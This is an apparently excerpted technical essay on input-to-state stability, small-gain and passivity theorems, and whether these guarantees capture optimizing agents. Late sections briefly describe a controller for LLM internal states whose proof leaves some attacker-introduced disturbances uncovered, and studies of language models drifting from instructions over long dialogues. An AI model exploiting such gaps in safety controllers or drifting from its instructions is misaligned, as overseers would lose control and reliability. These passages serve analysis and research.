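dx/dt = −2x + d, dz/dt = −z + 3x.

A disturbance of peak D leaves x within D/2 of its target, and this leaves z within 3D/2 of its own. For nonlinear systems, Sontag adds up Lyapunov functions. He chooses V₁ for z and V₂ for x so that

dV₁/dt ≤ θ(|x|) − α(|z|), dV₂/dt ≤ σ(|d|) − 2θ(|x|).

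x adds at most θ(|x|) to the rate of change of V₁, and V₂ falls at a rate of 2θ(|x|), so V₁ + V₂ is an ISS-Lyapunov function for the chain. For the marbles, V₁ = z²/2 and V₂ = 3x² work, with θ = 4.5x² and σ = 3d².

Designers can use this result to build a controller in stages. Sontag's example is a satellite that spins about three axes but has thrusters for only two. In suitable coordinates, his feedback rule makes two variables, z₂ and z₃, behave like marbles. The third follows

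dx/dt = −x³ + z₂x² − z₃x + z₂z₃.

The cubic term outweighs the others when |x| is large, so x is ISS with z₂ and z₃ as its disturbances, and the spin dies out about all three axes.

It isn't enough for each system in the chain to be globally asymptotically stable. Mironchenko gives the example

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂x₁², dx₂/dt = −x₂.

Each equation is stable when the other variable is zero, and x₂ decays to zero whatever x₁ does. But x₁ reaches infinity in finite time whenever both starting values are positive and their product exceeds 2. If both start at 2, for example, this takes about 0.35 time units. The chain fails because the x₁ equation is not ISS. With x₂ fixed at 1, x₁ grows without limit from any starting value above 1.

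A chain of ISS regulators can still amplify errors, because their gains multiply. If each car in a column can have a spacing error 1.2 times that of the car ahead, an error of 10 centimetres at the front can grow to 3.8 metres twenty cars back.

### A loop of two systems

Now let the second system push back on the first:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + a·x₂ + d, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + b·x₁.

On its own, x₁ would settle at d under a constant disturbance. In the loop, that displacement moves x₂ by b·d, which moves x₁ by a further ab·d, and so on. The contributions add up to

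d·(1 + ab + (ab)² + …) = d/(1 − ab),

provided that |ab| is below 1. With ab = 0.75, the successive contributions are d, 0.75d, 0.56d and so on, and x₁ ends up at 4d, four times as far from its target as it would be alone. With ab = 4, each trip round the loop returns four times what went in, and the pair diverges.

| ab | Lasting displacement of x₁ | Time to halve a starting error in the long run |
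|---|---|---|
| 0 | d | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2d | 2.4 |
| 0.75 | 4d | 5.2 |
| 0.99 | 100d | 138 |
| 4 | Grows without limit | Never |
| −4 | 0.2d | 0.7 |

As ab approaches 1 from below, the pair also recovers more slowly. The last row is the case a = 2, b = −2, which we discuss below.

### The small-gain theorem

Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, looked for conditions on the separate parts of a feedback loop that keep the whole loop bounded, without first assuming that the parts are linear or constant in time. One result was the *small-gain theorem*: a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is below 1.

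In a nonlinear system the gain is a function, so the product becomes a composition. Mareels and Hill gave a condition of this kind for inputs and outputs, and Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, added the effect of the starting states. Let γ₁₂ be the gain from x₂ to x₁, and γ₂₁ the gain from x₁ to x₂. If both systems are ISS and some function ρ of class K∞ satisfies

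(1 + ρ)∘γ₁₂∘(1 + ρ)∘γ₂₁(r) < r for every r > 0,

then the pair is ISS. Here ∘ means that each function acts on the result of the one to its right, and (1 + ρ)(r) is r + ρ(r). Without the factors containing ρ, the condition is just that an error of size r comes back smaller than r after one trip round the loop.

The proof is easiest to follow for linear gains g₁₂ and g₂₁ with product P. Let M₁ and M₂ be the largest values of |x₁| and |x₂| up to time t, and let B₁ and B₂ be the parts that come from the starting states and the outside disturbance. The two ISS bounds give

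M₁ ≤ B₁ + g₁₂M₂, M₂ ≤ B₂ + g₂₁M₁.

Substituting the second into the first gives M₁ ≤ B₁ + g₁₂B₂ + P·M₁, so if P is below 1,

M₁ ≤ (B₁ + g₁₂B₂)/(1 − P).

This limit doesn't depend on t, so neither state can go to infinity.

To show that the effect of the initial state fades, Jiang and colleagues treat time t/2 as the starting time. By time t, the influence of the state at t/2 has decayed, leaving only the outside disturbance and the other system's recent peak. The same substitution bounds the long-run errors in terms of the disturbance alone. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, finish the argument with the earlier theorem that stability and an asymptotic gain together imply ISS. In both steps, the factor 1/(1 − P) equals 1 + P + P² + …, with one term for each trip round the loop.

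### Why there has to be a margin

Dashkovskiy and colleagues show that the factors containing ρ are necessary. Consider

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂·(1 − exp(−|x₂|)) + d,

with the same equation for x₂, subscripts exchanged. (They print exp(−x₂), which gives the stated gain only when x₂ is not negative.) An error r in one system causes an error of at most r·(1 − exp(−r)) in the other, which is always less than r. But the shortfall, r·exp(−r), vanishes as r grows. A constant disturbance of 0.00045 can therefore hold both states at 10, and if both start above 10, they grow without limit.

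A later version of the theorem states the gains in terms of Lyapunov functions and has no separate margin. It requires each V to fall at a definite rate whenever it exceeds both the other system's influence and that of the outside disturbance, so the Lyapunov gains already include the margin.

The condition may also hold only for errors above some size. Jiang and colleagues prove that the pair is then practically ISS, meaning that its bound contains an extra constant. For example, take

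dx₁/dt = −x₁³ + x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁/2.

An error of size r in x₁ causes an error of up to r/2 in x₂, which can hold x₁ at the cube root of r/2. This is smaller than r only if r is greater than 0.71. Each system converges to zero on its own, but when connected they move away from zero, and x₁ settles at 0.71 or −0.71. If the condition instead holds only for small errors, the guarantee is local.

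### Making the loop gain small

A designer who controls one of the systems can often reduce its gain. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of systems, the designer can choose a feedback rule to achieve any desired gain function of class K∞, at least away from the target. For example, the pair with a = b = 2 diverges. If we add a further pull −kx₁ to the first system, its gain from x₂ falls to 2/(1 + k) and the loop gain falls to 4/(1 + k), so any k above 3 stabilizes the pair. With k = 7, the lasting displacement of x₁ is d/4.

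The same reasoning can determine when a digital controller should take its next measurement. Mironchenko describes a method, published by Paulo Tabuada in 2007, that treats the difference e between the last measurement and the present state as the second system. Suppose dx/dt = x + u and u is −2 times the last measured x. Then dx/dt = −x − 2e, so the gain from e to x is 2. If the controller measures again whenever |e| reaches |x|/4, the loop gain is at most 1/2 and x converges to zero. In this example, the controller measures about every 0.18 time units, each time after x has fallen by a fifth.

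### When gains are the wrong test

For a = 2 and b = −2, the product of the gains is 4, so the small-gain theorem doesn't apply, but the pair is still stable. When x₁ rises, it pushes x₂ down, and x₂ then pulls x₁ back. A constant disturbance d displaces x₁ by only d/5. Even the worst disturbance of peak D displaces x₁ by at most 0.66D in the long run, whereas x₁ alone could reach D. A gain measures the size of a response but not its sign, so the theorem's condition has to guarantee stability even if x₁ and x₂ reinforce each other.

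This is why the condition is sufficient but not necessary for a particular pair. It becomes necessary if we know only the partner's gain, because a partner with b = 2 has the same gain as one with b = −2 but makes the pair diverge. *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (2017) proves a general version for gains measured by signal energy, namely that a system forms a stable pair with every partner up to a given gain only if it meets the small-gain condition.

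Passivity, the property that stored energy never rises faster than the input supplies it, does take account of signs. With E = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, the pair with a = 2 and b = −2 satisfies

dE/dt = −x₁² − x₂² + x₁d.

The terms in x₁x₂ cancel because one system loses whatever energy the other gains from the connection. A similar cancellation, with suitable weights on the two squares, proves stability for any a and b of opposite signs, however large. The passivity test doesn't cover the stable pair with ab = 0.75, in which each system reinforces the other. Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *Converse passivity theorems*, show the converse, that a system that is stable with every passive partner must itself be passive.

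Passivity is therefore the better test when the systems push back on each other by exchanging something like energy, as connected mechanical parts do. But its conclusion can fail when signals are delayed. If the signals in the pair with ab = −4 take more than 0.60 time units to travel round the loop, the corrections arrive so late that the oscillations grow. A delay doesn't change a signal's peak, so a pair with |ab| below 1 stays stable however long the delay.

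For linear systems, the small-gain and passivity tests are closely related. *Passivity Analysis of Higher Order Evolutionary Dynamics and Population Games* (2016) turns statements about small gains into statements about passivity, using a known transformation that mixes a system's input with its output.

### Networks

With more than two systems, an error can return to its origin by many routes. The *cyclic condition* requires that, for every closed loop in the network, the composition of the gains along it is below the identity. If it holds, the network is ISS, provided that each system's own bound depends on the largest of the influences on it. The condition is not enough if the influences add up. Consider three systems, each of which follows

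dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + 0.6·(sum of the other two states).

A loop through two systems has gain 0.36, and a loop through all three has gain 0.216. But if all three states equal x, each grows at the rate 0.2x, so the network diverges.

When influences add up, Dashkovskiy and colleagues collect the gains in a matrix Γ, whose entry γᵢⱼ is the gain from system j to system i. With linear gains, the network is ISS if the *spectral radius* of Γ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. The spectral radius is 1.2 for the three systems above. For two systems it is the square root of |ab|, so the test gives the earlier condition. For nonlinear gains, they take any list of errors that are not all zero, enlarge each error by a margin, and then apply the gains. They require at least one entry of the result to be smaller than the same entry in the original list.

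When the spectral radius is below 1, there are positive weights sᵢ such that

sᵢ > Σⱼ γᵢⱼsⱼ for every i.

These weights set how large an error to tolerate in each system. If each system has a Lyapunov function Vᵢ and the gains are stated in terms of these functions, the largest ratio Vᵢ/sᵢ is a Lyapunov function for the whole network. For a = 3 and b = 0.25, the weights 1 and 0.3 work. If |x₁| is the larger ratio, then |x₂| is at most 0.3|x₁|, and its push on x₁ is at most 0.9|x₁|, which is less than the pull. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) extends the construction to nonlinear gains by rescaling each Vᵢ with a function instead of a number.

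Checking weights also takes much less computation than checking loops. *Reduction of the small gain condition for large-scale interconnections* (2012) gives a formula for the largest possible number of loops, which comes to about 9.9 million for ten systems. The formula counts each loop once for every starting point, although the starting point doesn't affect the condition. Counting each loop only once gives a maximum of 1,112,073.

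Zhou and colleagues applied this idea with all weights equal to 1 in their earlier neural certificates for vehicle platoons, which is why their error bound doesn't depend on the number of vehicles.

Such a bound matters because networks grow, and a condition that holds at every finite size may give a worse guarantee with each added system. Researchers study this by letting the number of systems be infinite. An endless chain in which each system has gain 2 from the one before has no loops, so it satisfies the cyclic condition trivially. But the errors double at every link, so no single bound covers them all. *A Lyapunov-based small-gain theorem for infinite networks* (2019) notes that the classic finite conditions can fail even for linear systems. It proves that a spectral radius below 1 is enough if each system is exponentially ISS, but the endless chain has a spectral radius of 2, so the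 result does not apply to it.

*Nonlinear small-gain theorems for input-to-state stability of infinite interconnections* (Mironchenko, Kawan and Glück, 2020) gives a nonlinear condition that reduces to a condition on the spectral radius when the gains are linear. For networks that run in steps, *A relaxed small-gain theorem for infinite networks* (2020) proves a condition that every exponentially ISS network satisfies, and applies it to urban traffic. The theory is still less complete than for finite networks. *The Small-Gain Condition for Infinite Networks Modeled on $\ell^{\infty}$-Spaces* (Kawan, 2025) describes the existing results as too narrow to fully extend the finite theory, and develops a common framework for finite and infinite networks.

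### Two thermostats in one room

All these theorems assume that the systems can be at their targets at the same time. Put two thermostats with integral action in one room, and set one to 22 degrees and the other to 18. Each can heat or cool. If T is the room temperature and u₁ and u₂ are their outputs in watts, then

du₁/dt = k(22 − T), du₂/dt = k(18 − T).

Either thermostat would bring the room exactly to its own setting if the other were switched off. With both on, their total output changes at the rate 2k(20 − T), as if a single thermostat were set to 20, and the room settles there. But the difference u₁ − u₂ keeps growing at the rate 4k, whatever the temperature. If k is 50 watts per hour for each degree of error, then once the room has settled, the first thermostat increases its heating by 100 watts every hour and the second increases its cooling by the same amount. After a day, 2.4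 kilowatts of extra heating offset 2.4 kilowatts of extra cooling.

There is no joint equilibrium, because u₁ is constant only when the room is at 22 degrees and u₂ only when it is at 18. The gains also point to a problem. If the room responds quickly, each thermostat eventually cancels any change in the other's output watt for watt, so each gain is exactly 1. This is the two-system example with a = b = −1, where ab = 1 and d/(1 − ab) is infinite.

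Someone who recorded only the temperature would notice nothing wrong. Powers's test would indicate good control around 20 degrees, even though neither thermostat has that target. Jiang and colleagues' general theorem, which bounds outputs instead of states, excludes such cases by requiring that the state stay bounded whenever the inputs and outputs do. The thermostats don't meet this requirement when the temperature is the output.

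In a real room the drift ends when one machine reaches its limit. If that is the heater, the cooler can still work harder and brings the room to 18 degrees; if it is the cooler, the heater brings the room to 22. The room therefore ends up at the stronger machine's thermostat setting, while the weaker machine runs at full power against it.

Even when both thermostats have the same setting, if their sensor readings differ by 0.1 degrees, their outputs still drift apart by 5 watts per hour, or 3.6 kilowatts in a month. Adding −λu₁ and −λu₂ to the equations limits the drift by making each output decay slowly. With settings of 22 and 18 and λ = 0.1 per hour, the difference between the outputs stops growing at 2 kilowatts. However, the thermostats then no longer remove constant disturbances completely. Using a single integrator for the room prevents the drift and still removes constant disturbances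 completely.

### Checking a network

1. Solve for the joint equilibrium first. Set the outside disturbance to zero and every rate of change to zero at once, including those of the controllers' internal variables. If there is no solution, or it isn't the intended target, no gain calculation will help.
2. Draw an arrow from each system to every system it disturbs. Group together the systems that can reach one another along the arrows. The groups form a chain, so it is enough to check that each group is ISS.
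3. Find an upper bound on the gain of every arrow. A gain measured by experiment is only a lower bound. The units may differ from arrow to arrow, since they cancel around any loop.
4. For linear gains, compute the spectral radius or look for weights. For nonlinear gains, check the condition at both small and large errors, with a margin that grows without limit.
5. If the test fails, use what you know about signs and try passivity, or strengthen the pull of one system in the loop. Failure of the gain test alone doesn't prove that the network is unstable.

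A running network can also show signs of trouble:

| What you observe | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The systems recover much more slowly together than apart | They reinforce each other, and the loop gain is close to 1 |
| Oscillations grow when you add a delay | The loop depends on well-timed corrections |
| Small errors die out but large ones grow | The loop gain is too high for large errors |
| The states settle near their targets but not on them, with no outside disturbance | The loop gain is too high for small errors, or the targets conflict |
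| Two outputs grow in opposite directions while the measured variable stays still | Integrating controllers have conflicting targets |
| Errors increase from one system to the next | The gains along a chain are above 1 |

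## Judging whether these guarantees describe an optimizing agent

Flint's definition of an optimizing system doesn't specify whether perturbations are occasional or never stop. Asymptotic stability is the natural way to make the definition precise if they are occasional, but input-to-state stability (ISS) looks like the better candidate if they can continue forever.

### The case for asymptotic stability

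A review posted under *The ground of optimization* calls the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system that is still in its basin of attraction must tend towards the target. On this view, an optimizing system is just an attractor with its basin.

This reading depends only on how the system moves when nothing disturbs it, so it doesn't require choosing a class of disturbances. It also settles a conflict between two of Flint's remarks. Flint denies that a satellite in orbit is an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. Later he gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that he counts as a target set. Asymptotic stability supports the first remark, because without drag every orbit has neighbouring orbits that never approach it.

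This reading also accounts for persistent disturbances, because asymptotic stability already implies that the system tolerates them if they are weak enough and it starts near the target.

### The case for ISS

The earlier system dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)·d moves exactly like the marble when d = 0, so a definition based only on undisturbed motion must classify the two alike. But a bounded disturbance can drive this system to infinity, which can't happen to the marble. If robustness is part of what makes something an optimizing system, the definition has to account for disturbances. ISS does, and it also covers disturbances that keep recurring, such as the vandal who returns to the building site every night.

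ISS also provides a measure of degree, the gain. Flint describes a gradual scale from a ball rolling into a valley to a ball with a robot that will carry it over any barrier, and the gain makes part of this scale precise.

However, full ISS is too strict a test for whether a system is an optimizing agent. It must hold from every starting state and for disturbances of every size, while Flint writes that every basin is finite and that a system pushed beyond its rim "dies". The building crew can't keep up with an unlimited number of vandals, and a large enough gradient error sends the square-root program to −√2. These examples meet the weaker requirement of local ISS, but so does every asymptotically stable system.

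Asymptotic stability and ISS differ in kind when the basin is unbounded. For example, the earlier system dx/dt = −x/(1 + x²) + d is globally asymptotically stable but not even small-disturbance ISS. The difference hardly matters for a house or a tree, whose states all lie in a bounded region. There, ISS adds a numerical bound on how far a disturbance of a given size can move the state. Two marbles with a = 1 and a = 0.001 are both asymptotically stable, but a steady push of 0.01 moves the first by 0.01 and the second by 10.

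Asymptotic stability is therefore a reasonable test of whether a system has a target, and an ISS bound can describe how well the system holds that target and against which disturbances. Several objections apply to both.

### The marble qualifies

A marble in a damped bowl is asymptotically stable and ISS, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. One reader of Flint's essay gave the similar example of a metal bar, whose temperature evens out after someone heats one end.

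Flint accepts the ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. In *Defining optimization*, a list of hard cases for any definition, the Dovetail research group similarly counts attractors as optimizers and reserves the word "agents" for a more interesting class.

Philosophers of biology have long faced this problem. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) follow the philosopher Ernest Nagel in identifying goal-directed behaviour by two properties. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a trajectory after a perturbation, and *plasticity* is the tendency to find that trajectory from different starting points. The reviewer argues that plasticity implies persistence unless the perturbation continues.

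Nagel denied that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed. Lee and McShea explain in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* that he required an internal mechanism with several parts that respond to one another, as in a torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship. Babcock and McShea accept that even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, but they deny that it is an agent, because the gravitational field that directs it lies outside it. They contrast a swimmer carried away from the shore by a current with one who directs her own movement, swimming out to escape noisy children.

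Both replies appeal to something that stability theory leaves out. A motor that holds a shaft in position can obey dx/dt = −2x + d, just like the marble. Every guarantee in this family depends only on the equation, so the same guarantees hold for both, with the same gain. To tell them apart, we have to intervene, for example by cutting the motor's power. Its pull then disappears, and the shaft stays wherever the next push leaves it.

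Babcock and McShea describe a comparable experiment on dung beetles, which walk away from a dung pile in a straight line despite obstacles. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way. This shows that the behaviour depends on light from the sky, much as covering the cursor in Powers's experiment showed that control depended on seeing it.

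### A large enough target makes the claim empty

A billiard ball that stays on a table 2.5 metres long and 1.3 metres wide is never more than 1.41 metres from the centre, whatever disturbs it, so it is ultimately bounded. If we take the whole table as the target, the ball's distance from the target is always zero, so it is also ISS with zero gain and by this measure does better than any thermostat.

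Flint rules out such cases by requiring the target set to be small compared with the basin. He uses this requirement to exclude a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring any in from outside. He also excludes the universe as a whole, which tends towards disorder, because nearly all of its possible configurations are already disordered.

A commenter noted that one can inflate the ratio of basin size to target size at will. If a program has a hundred extra bits that it resets to zero at every step, its basin grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ while its target stays the same size. Such additions don't change the gain from a named disturbance to a named error. A better requirement is that the radius be small compared with how far the same disturbance would move the same variable without the supposed agent. The billiard ball fails this requirement because nothing about it reduces the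 effect of a push.

### The analyst chooses the target and the disturbances

If the target is "all balls at rest", friction brings a billiard table back to it after every push. Flint says the table has no robust dimensions, because moving a ball changes where the balls come to rest, but his configurations include velocities, at least in his example of the ball in the valley. A satellite with a little drag has no tendency to return to its orbit, but as a commenter pointed out, it does tend to end up as wreckage on the ground. A rocket that corrects the orbit is part of the system if the target is the orbit, but a disturbance if the target is wreckage on the ground.

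The verdict depends on which target and disturbance we choose, but it isn't arbitrary. Once we have chosen them, whether the bound holds is a matter of fact, just as an object has a definite speed once we choose what to measure it against.

The choice of target would be meaningless if every system passed the test for some informative target. *Defining optimization* considers the argument that whatever a system does, one can call exactly that outcome its target. Disturbing the system usually refutes this. For example, a disturbed satellite doesn't return to the path it would have taken. A pond is a harder case, because if someone pours in a bucket of hot water, its temperature soon returns to the course set by the weather. But if the weather changes, the pond's temperature changes with it instead of staying on the original course. The test must therefore include lasting disturbances that would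 change the outcome if nothing opposed them.

A guarantee can also be narrower than it sounds because it covers only some kinds of disturbance. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) proves that a controller can keep a language model's internal state inside a safe region despite bounded disturbances. The proof assumes that these disturbances enter only where the controller acts, for example as errors in the correction it applies. The paper notes that other disturbances aren't covered, and an attacker could introduce those.

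### Disturbances inside the agent

An agent's own workings can also go wrong. Flint describes a self-driving car that can recover if someone moves it to another street but not if someone changes critical bits in its computer. In his valley example, flipping the sign of some calculations could make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest.

This is a serious problem for both definitions if they apply to the whole physical system, as Flint intends. Suppose a robot stores its target position r in memory and moves an object at x towards it:

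dx/dt = −a(x − r), dr/dt = 0.

If someone changes r by 3, x ends up 3 units from the old target and stays there. Nothing restores r, so the robot and its memory together are not asymptotically stable. If a fault keeps changing r in one direction, x follows it without limit, so the system isn't ISS either. The robot fails both tests because it is what Flint calls *retargetable*, meaning that a microscopic change can give it a new target. Yet he suggests that this property may bring us close to the idea of an agent.

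One solution is to take x = r as the target set, so that the robot's task is to match whatever its memory contains. The robot then meets the definition, but the guarantee no longer specifies where the object will be. Another is to protect the memory. If the robot keeps three copies of r and resets any copy that differs from the other two, it recovers from a fault in one copy but not from the same fault in two at once. A third is to apply the definition only to disturbances in the surroundings and list internal faults separately.

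Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, treat the agent's own mistakes as the disturbance. In the systems they survey, a language model sets goals and limits for a fast conventional controller. They split each of the model's choices into an ideal choice and an error. If the controller is ISS, a bounded error leads to a bounded deviation. They call this "a design template, not a theorem" and say formal stability proofs are widely lacking. Their condition limits only the probability of a large error, so one may still occur over a long run.

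### Agents that explore, give up or never arrive

Some agents leave a good state on purpose. An extremum-seeking controller does this continuously, and its dither widens the bound by a known amount. An animal that leaves a good feeding site one day in ten to look for a better one is harder to describe with a distance bound. Any bound wide enough to cover its trips is very loose on the other nine days, so a bound on the share of time it spends at the site would describe it better.

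Agents also abandon goals. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, describe goals as transient attractors and count coherent abandonment among the ways in which goal-directed behaviour properly ends. Asymptotic stability concerns the infinite future, so someone who looks for lost keys for ten minutes and then sensibly stops doesn't satisfy it. Flint suggests requiring the tendency only up to some time T to handle power sources that run out, which would also cover the search. *Defining optimization* also allows optimization to be a temporary property of a trajectory. A bound up to time T is useful only if T is long enough for the effect of the starting state to fade.

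Other optimizers have no target state to return to. Flint notes that a person trying to make money has a direction but no upper limit to reach. Replacing the target with a quantity that tends to increase would require a further restriction because, as Flint replied to commenters, every system increases some quantity. An algorithm may also solve its problem in one step. A program that minimizes 3x² − 12x by calculating 12/(2·3) = 2 never corrects the result if someone later overwrites it. The program is an optimizer in the ordinary sense, but neither asymptotic stability nor ISS describes it.

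### The heated house

A heated house shows what is left once we take these objections into account. Suppose that the thermostat is set to 20 °C and the outdoor temperature is usually 5 °C, at which the heater's normal output keeps the house at exactly 20. Let x be the indoor temperature's deviation from 20, w the outdoor temperature's deviation from 5, and u the change in heating, measured by how many degrees it would eventually warm the house. With time in hours,

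20·dx/dt = −x + w + u.

At fixed output, u = 0 and a lasting outdoor change of 10 degrees eventually moves the house by 10 degrees. The same is true with no heater at all, although the house is then colder. If the thermostat sets u = −9x, the right side becomes −10x + w, and the same change moves the house by only 1 degree. The heater has a limit, however. Suppose it can keep the house at most 33 degrees warmer than the outdoors:

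| Outdoors | Indoors, fixed output | Indoors, thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| −5 °C | 10 °C | 19 °C |
| −15 °C | 0 °C | 18 °C |
| −25 °C | −10 °C | 8 °C |

Below −15 °C outdoors, the heater is at full power, and each further degree of cold lowers the indoor temperature by one degree.

The house is ISS in every one of these cases: with the thermostat, with fixed output, and even with the heater at its limit. Heat leaks through the walls, so a bounded outdoor temperature always leaves a bounded indoor temperature. The yes-or-no question therefore fails to detect the thermostat. A comparison detects it:

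| What to report | Heated house |
|---|---|
| Target | 20 °C indoors |
| Disturbance | Outdoor temperature, in any pattern over time, measured from 5 °C |
| Gain without the thermostat | 1 |
| Gain with the thermostat | 0.1 |
| Where control fails | Below −15 °C, when the heater is at full power, and above about 21.7 °C, when it is off |

This profile resembles Powers's stability factor, but it also includes the limits of control and covers the worst disturbance pattern rather than a typical one.

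Other disturbances need separate entries. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, the thermostat makes the house 1.8 degrees too cold. The same fault has no effect when the heating runs at fixed output, so the thermostat introduced this sensitivity.

How quickly the disturbance changes also matters. If the outdoor temperature swings by 10 degrees either way over a day, the indoor temperature swings by 1.9 degrees at fixed output and 0.9 with the thermostat, so the thermostat only roughly halves the swing. A stone house that responds ten times as slowly would swing by only 0.2 degrees without any heating. Daily swings alone can therefore make the thermostat look weak and a slow response look like temperature control. A long cold spell reveals the difference, because the unheated stone house eventually cools by the full 10 degrees.

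### A thermostat and a planner

The profile can distinguish a controlled house from an uncontrolled one, and a strong controller from a weak one, but not a thermostat from a planner. Suppose a planner expects normal weather from now on and chooses the heating that minimizes the total of 99x² + u² over all future time. By the standard theory of the linear-quadratic regulator, its best plan is u = −9x. This is the same rule the thermostat follows, so the two behave identically and have the same profile.

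To look for a difference between a thermostat and a planner, we can change the house instead of the weather. If someone reverses the heater's control wires, the thermostat turns the heat down when the house is slightly too cold, and keeps lowering it until the house is as cold as the street. A planner that learns from experience could discover the change and reverse its commands. If the heater broke, a more capable planner might close the shutters or light a fire.

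The review under Flint's essay makes this the main distinction, describing agency as optimization plus learning, the ability to steer a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one the agent is in. The reviewer warns that without this distinction, a definition meant to identify dangerous AI would also cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions. One could extend the profile to test for this ability by measuring the gain in many differently built houses and reporting how many keep it low. Even a low gain in many houses would not prove that the system plans, since an engineer could give a simple thermostat a rule that reverses its output whenever the error keeps growing.

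### Drift in long dialogues

Few measurements of AI agents use this vocabulary. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models depart further from their instructions as a conversation continues. At each turn they measured how much a model's next-word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, their reference for keeping to the goal. In one task, a model rewrote a text over eight turns under fixed rules while receiving increasingly strong requests to break them. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline, and reminders of the goal reduced their average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent. Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift settles at a stable level, which reminders lower. By their own estimates, however, reminders lowered this level from 20.4 to 17.6 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for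 one with 70 billion.

The measurements show no runaway growth in these short dialogues, but they don't establish a bound. The paper's ISS-like formula assumes bounded noise and a pull towards the stable level. As evidence for the pull, Dongre and colleagues report that divergence tends to fall after a high value, with a fitted slope that is always negative. But independent random values around a fixed average would give a slope of −1, and three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of that. Another is −2.44, which would mean that deviations grow by 44 per cent per turn while alternating above and below the stable level. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) uses a similar attractor picture only as a heuristic, because researchers can't access a deployed system's true state or the rule by which it changes. The rewriting task can't be used to measure a gain either,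 since the pressure to break the rules rises from turn to turn. An experimenter would have to hold that pressure constant for many more turns and repeat the test at several strengths.
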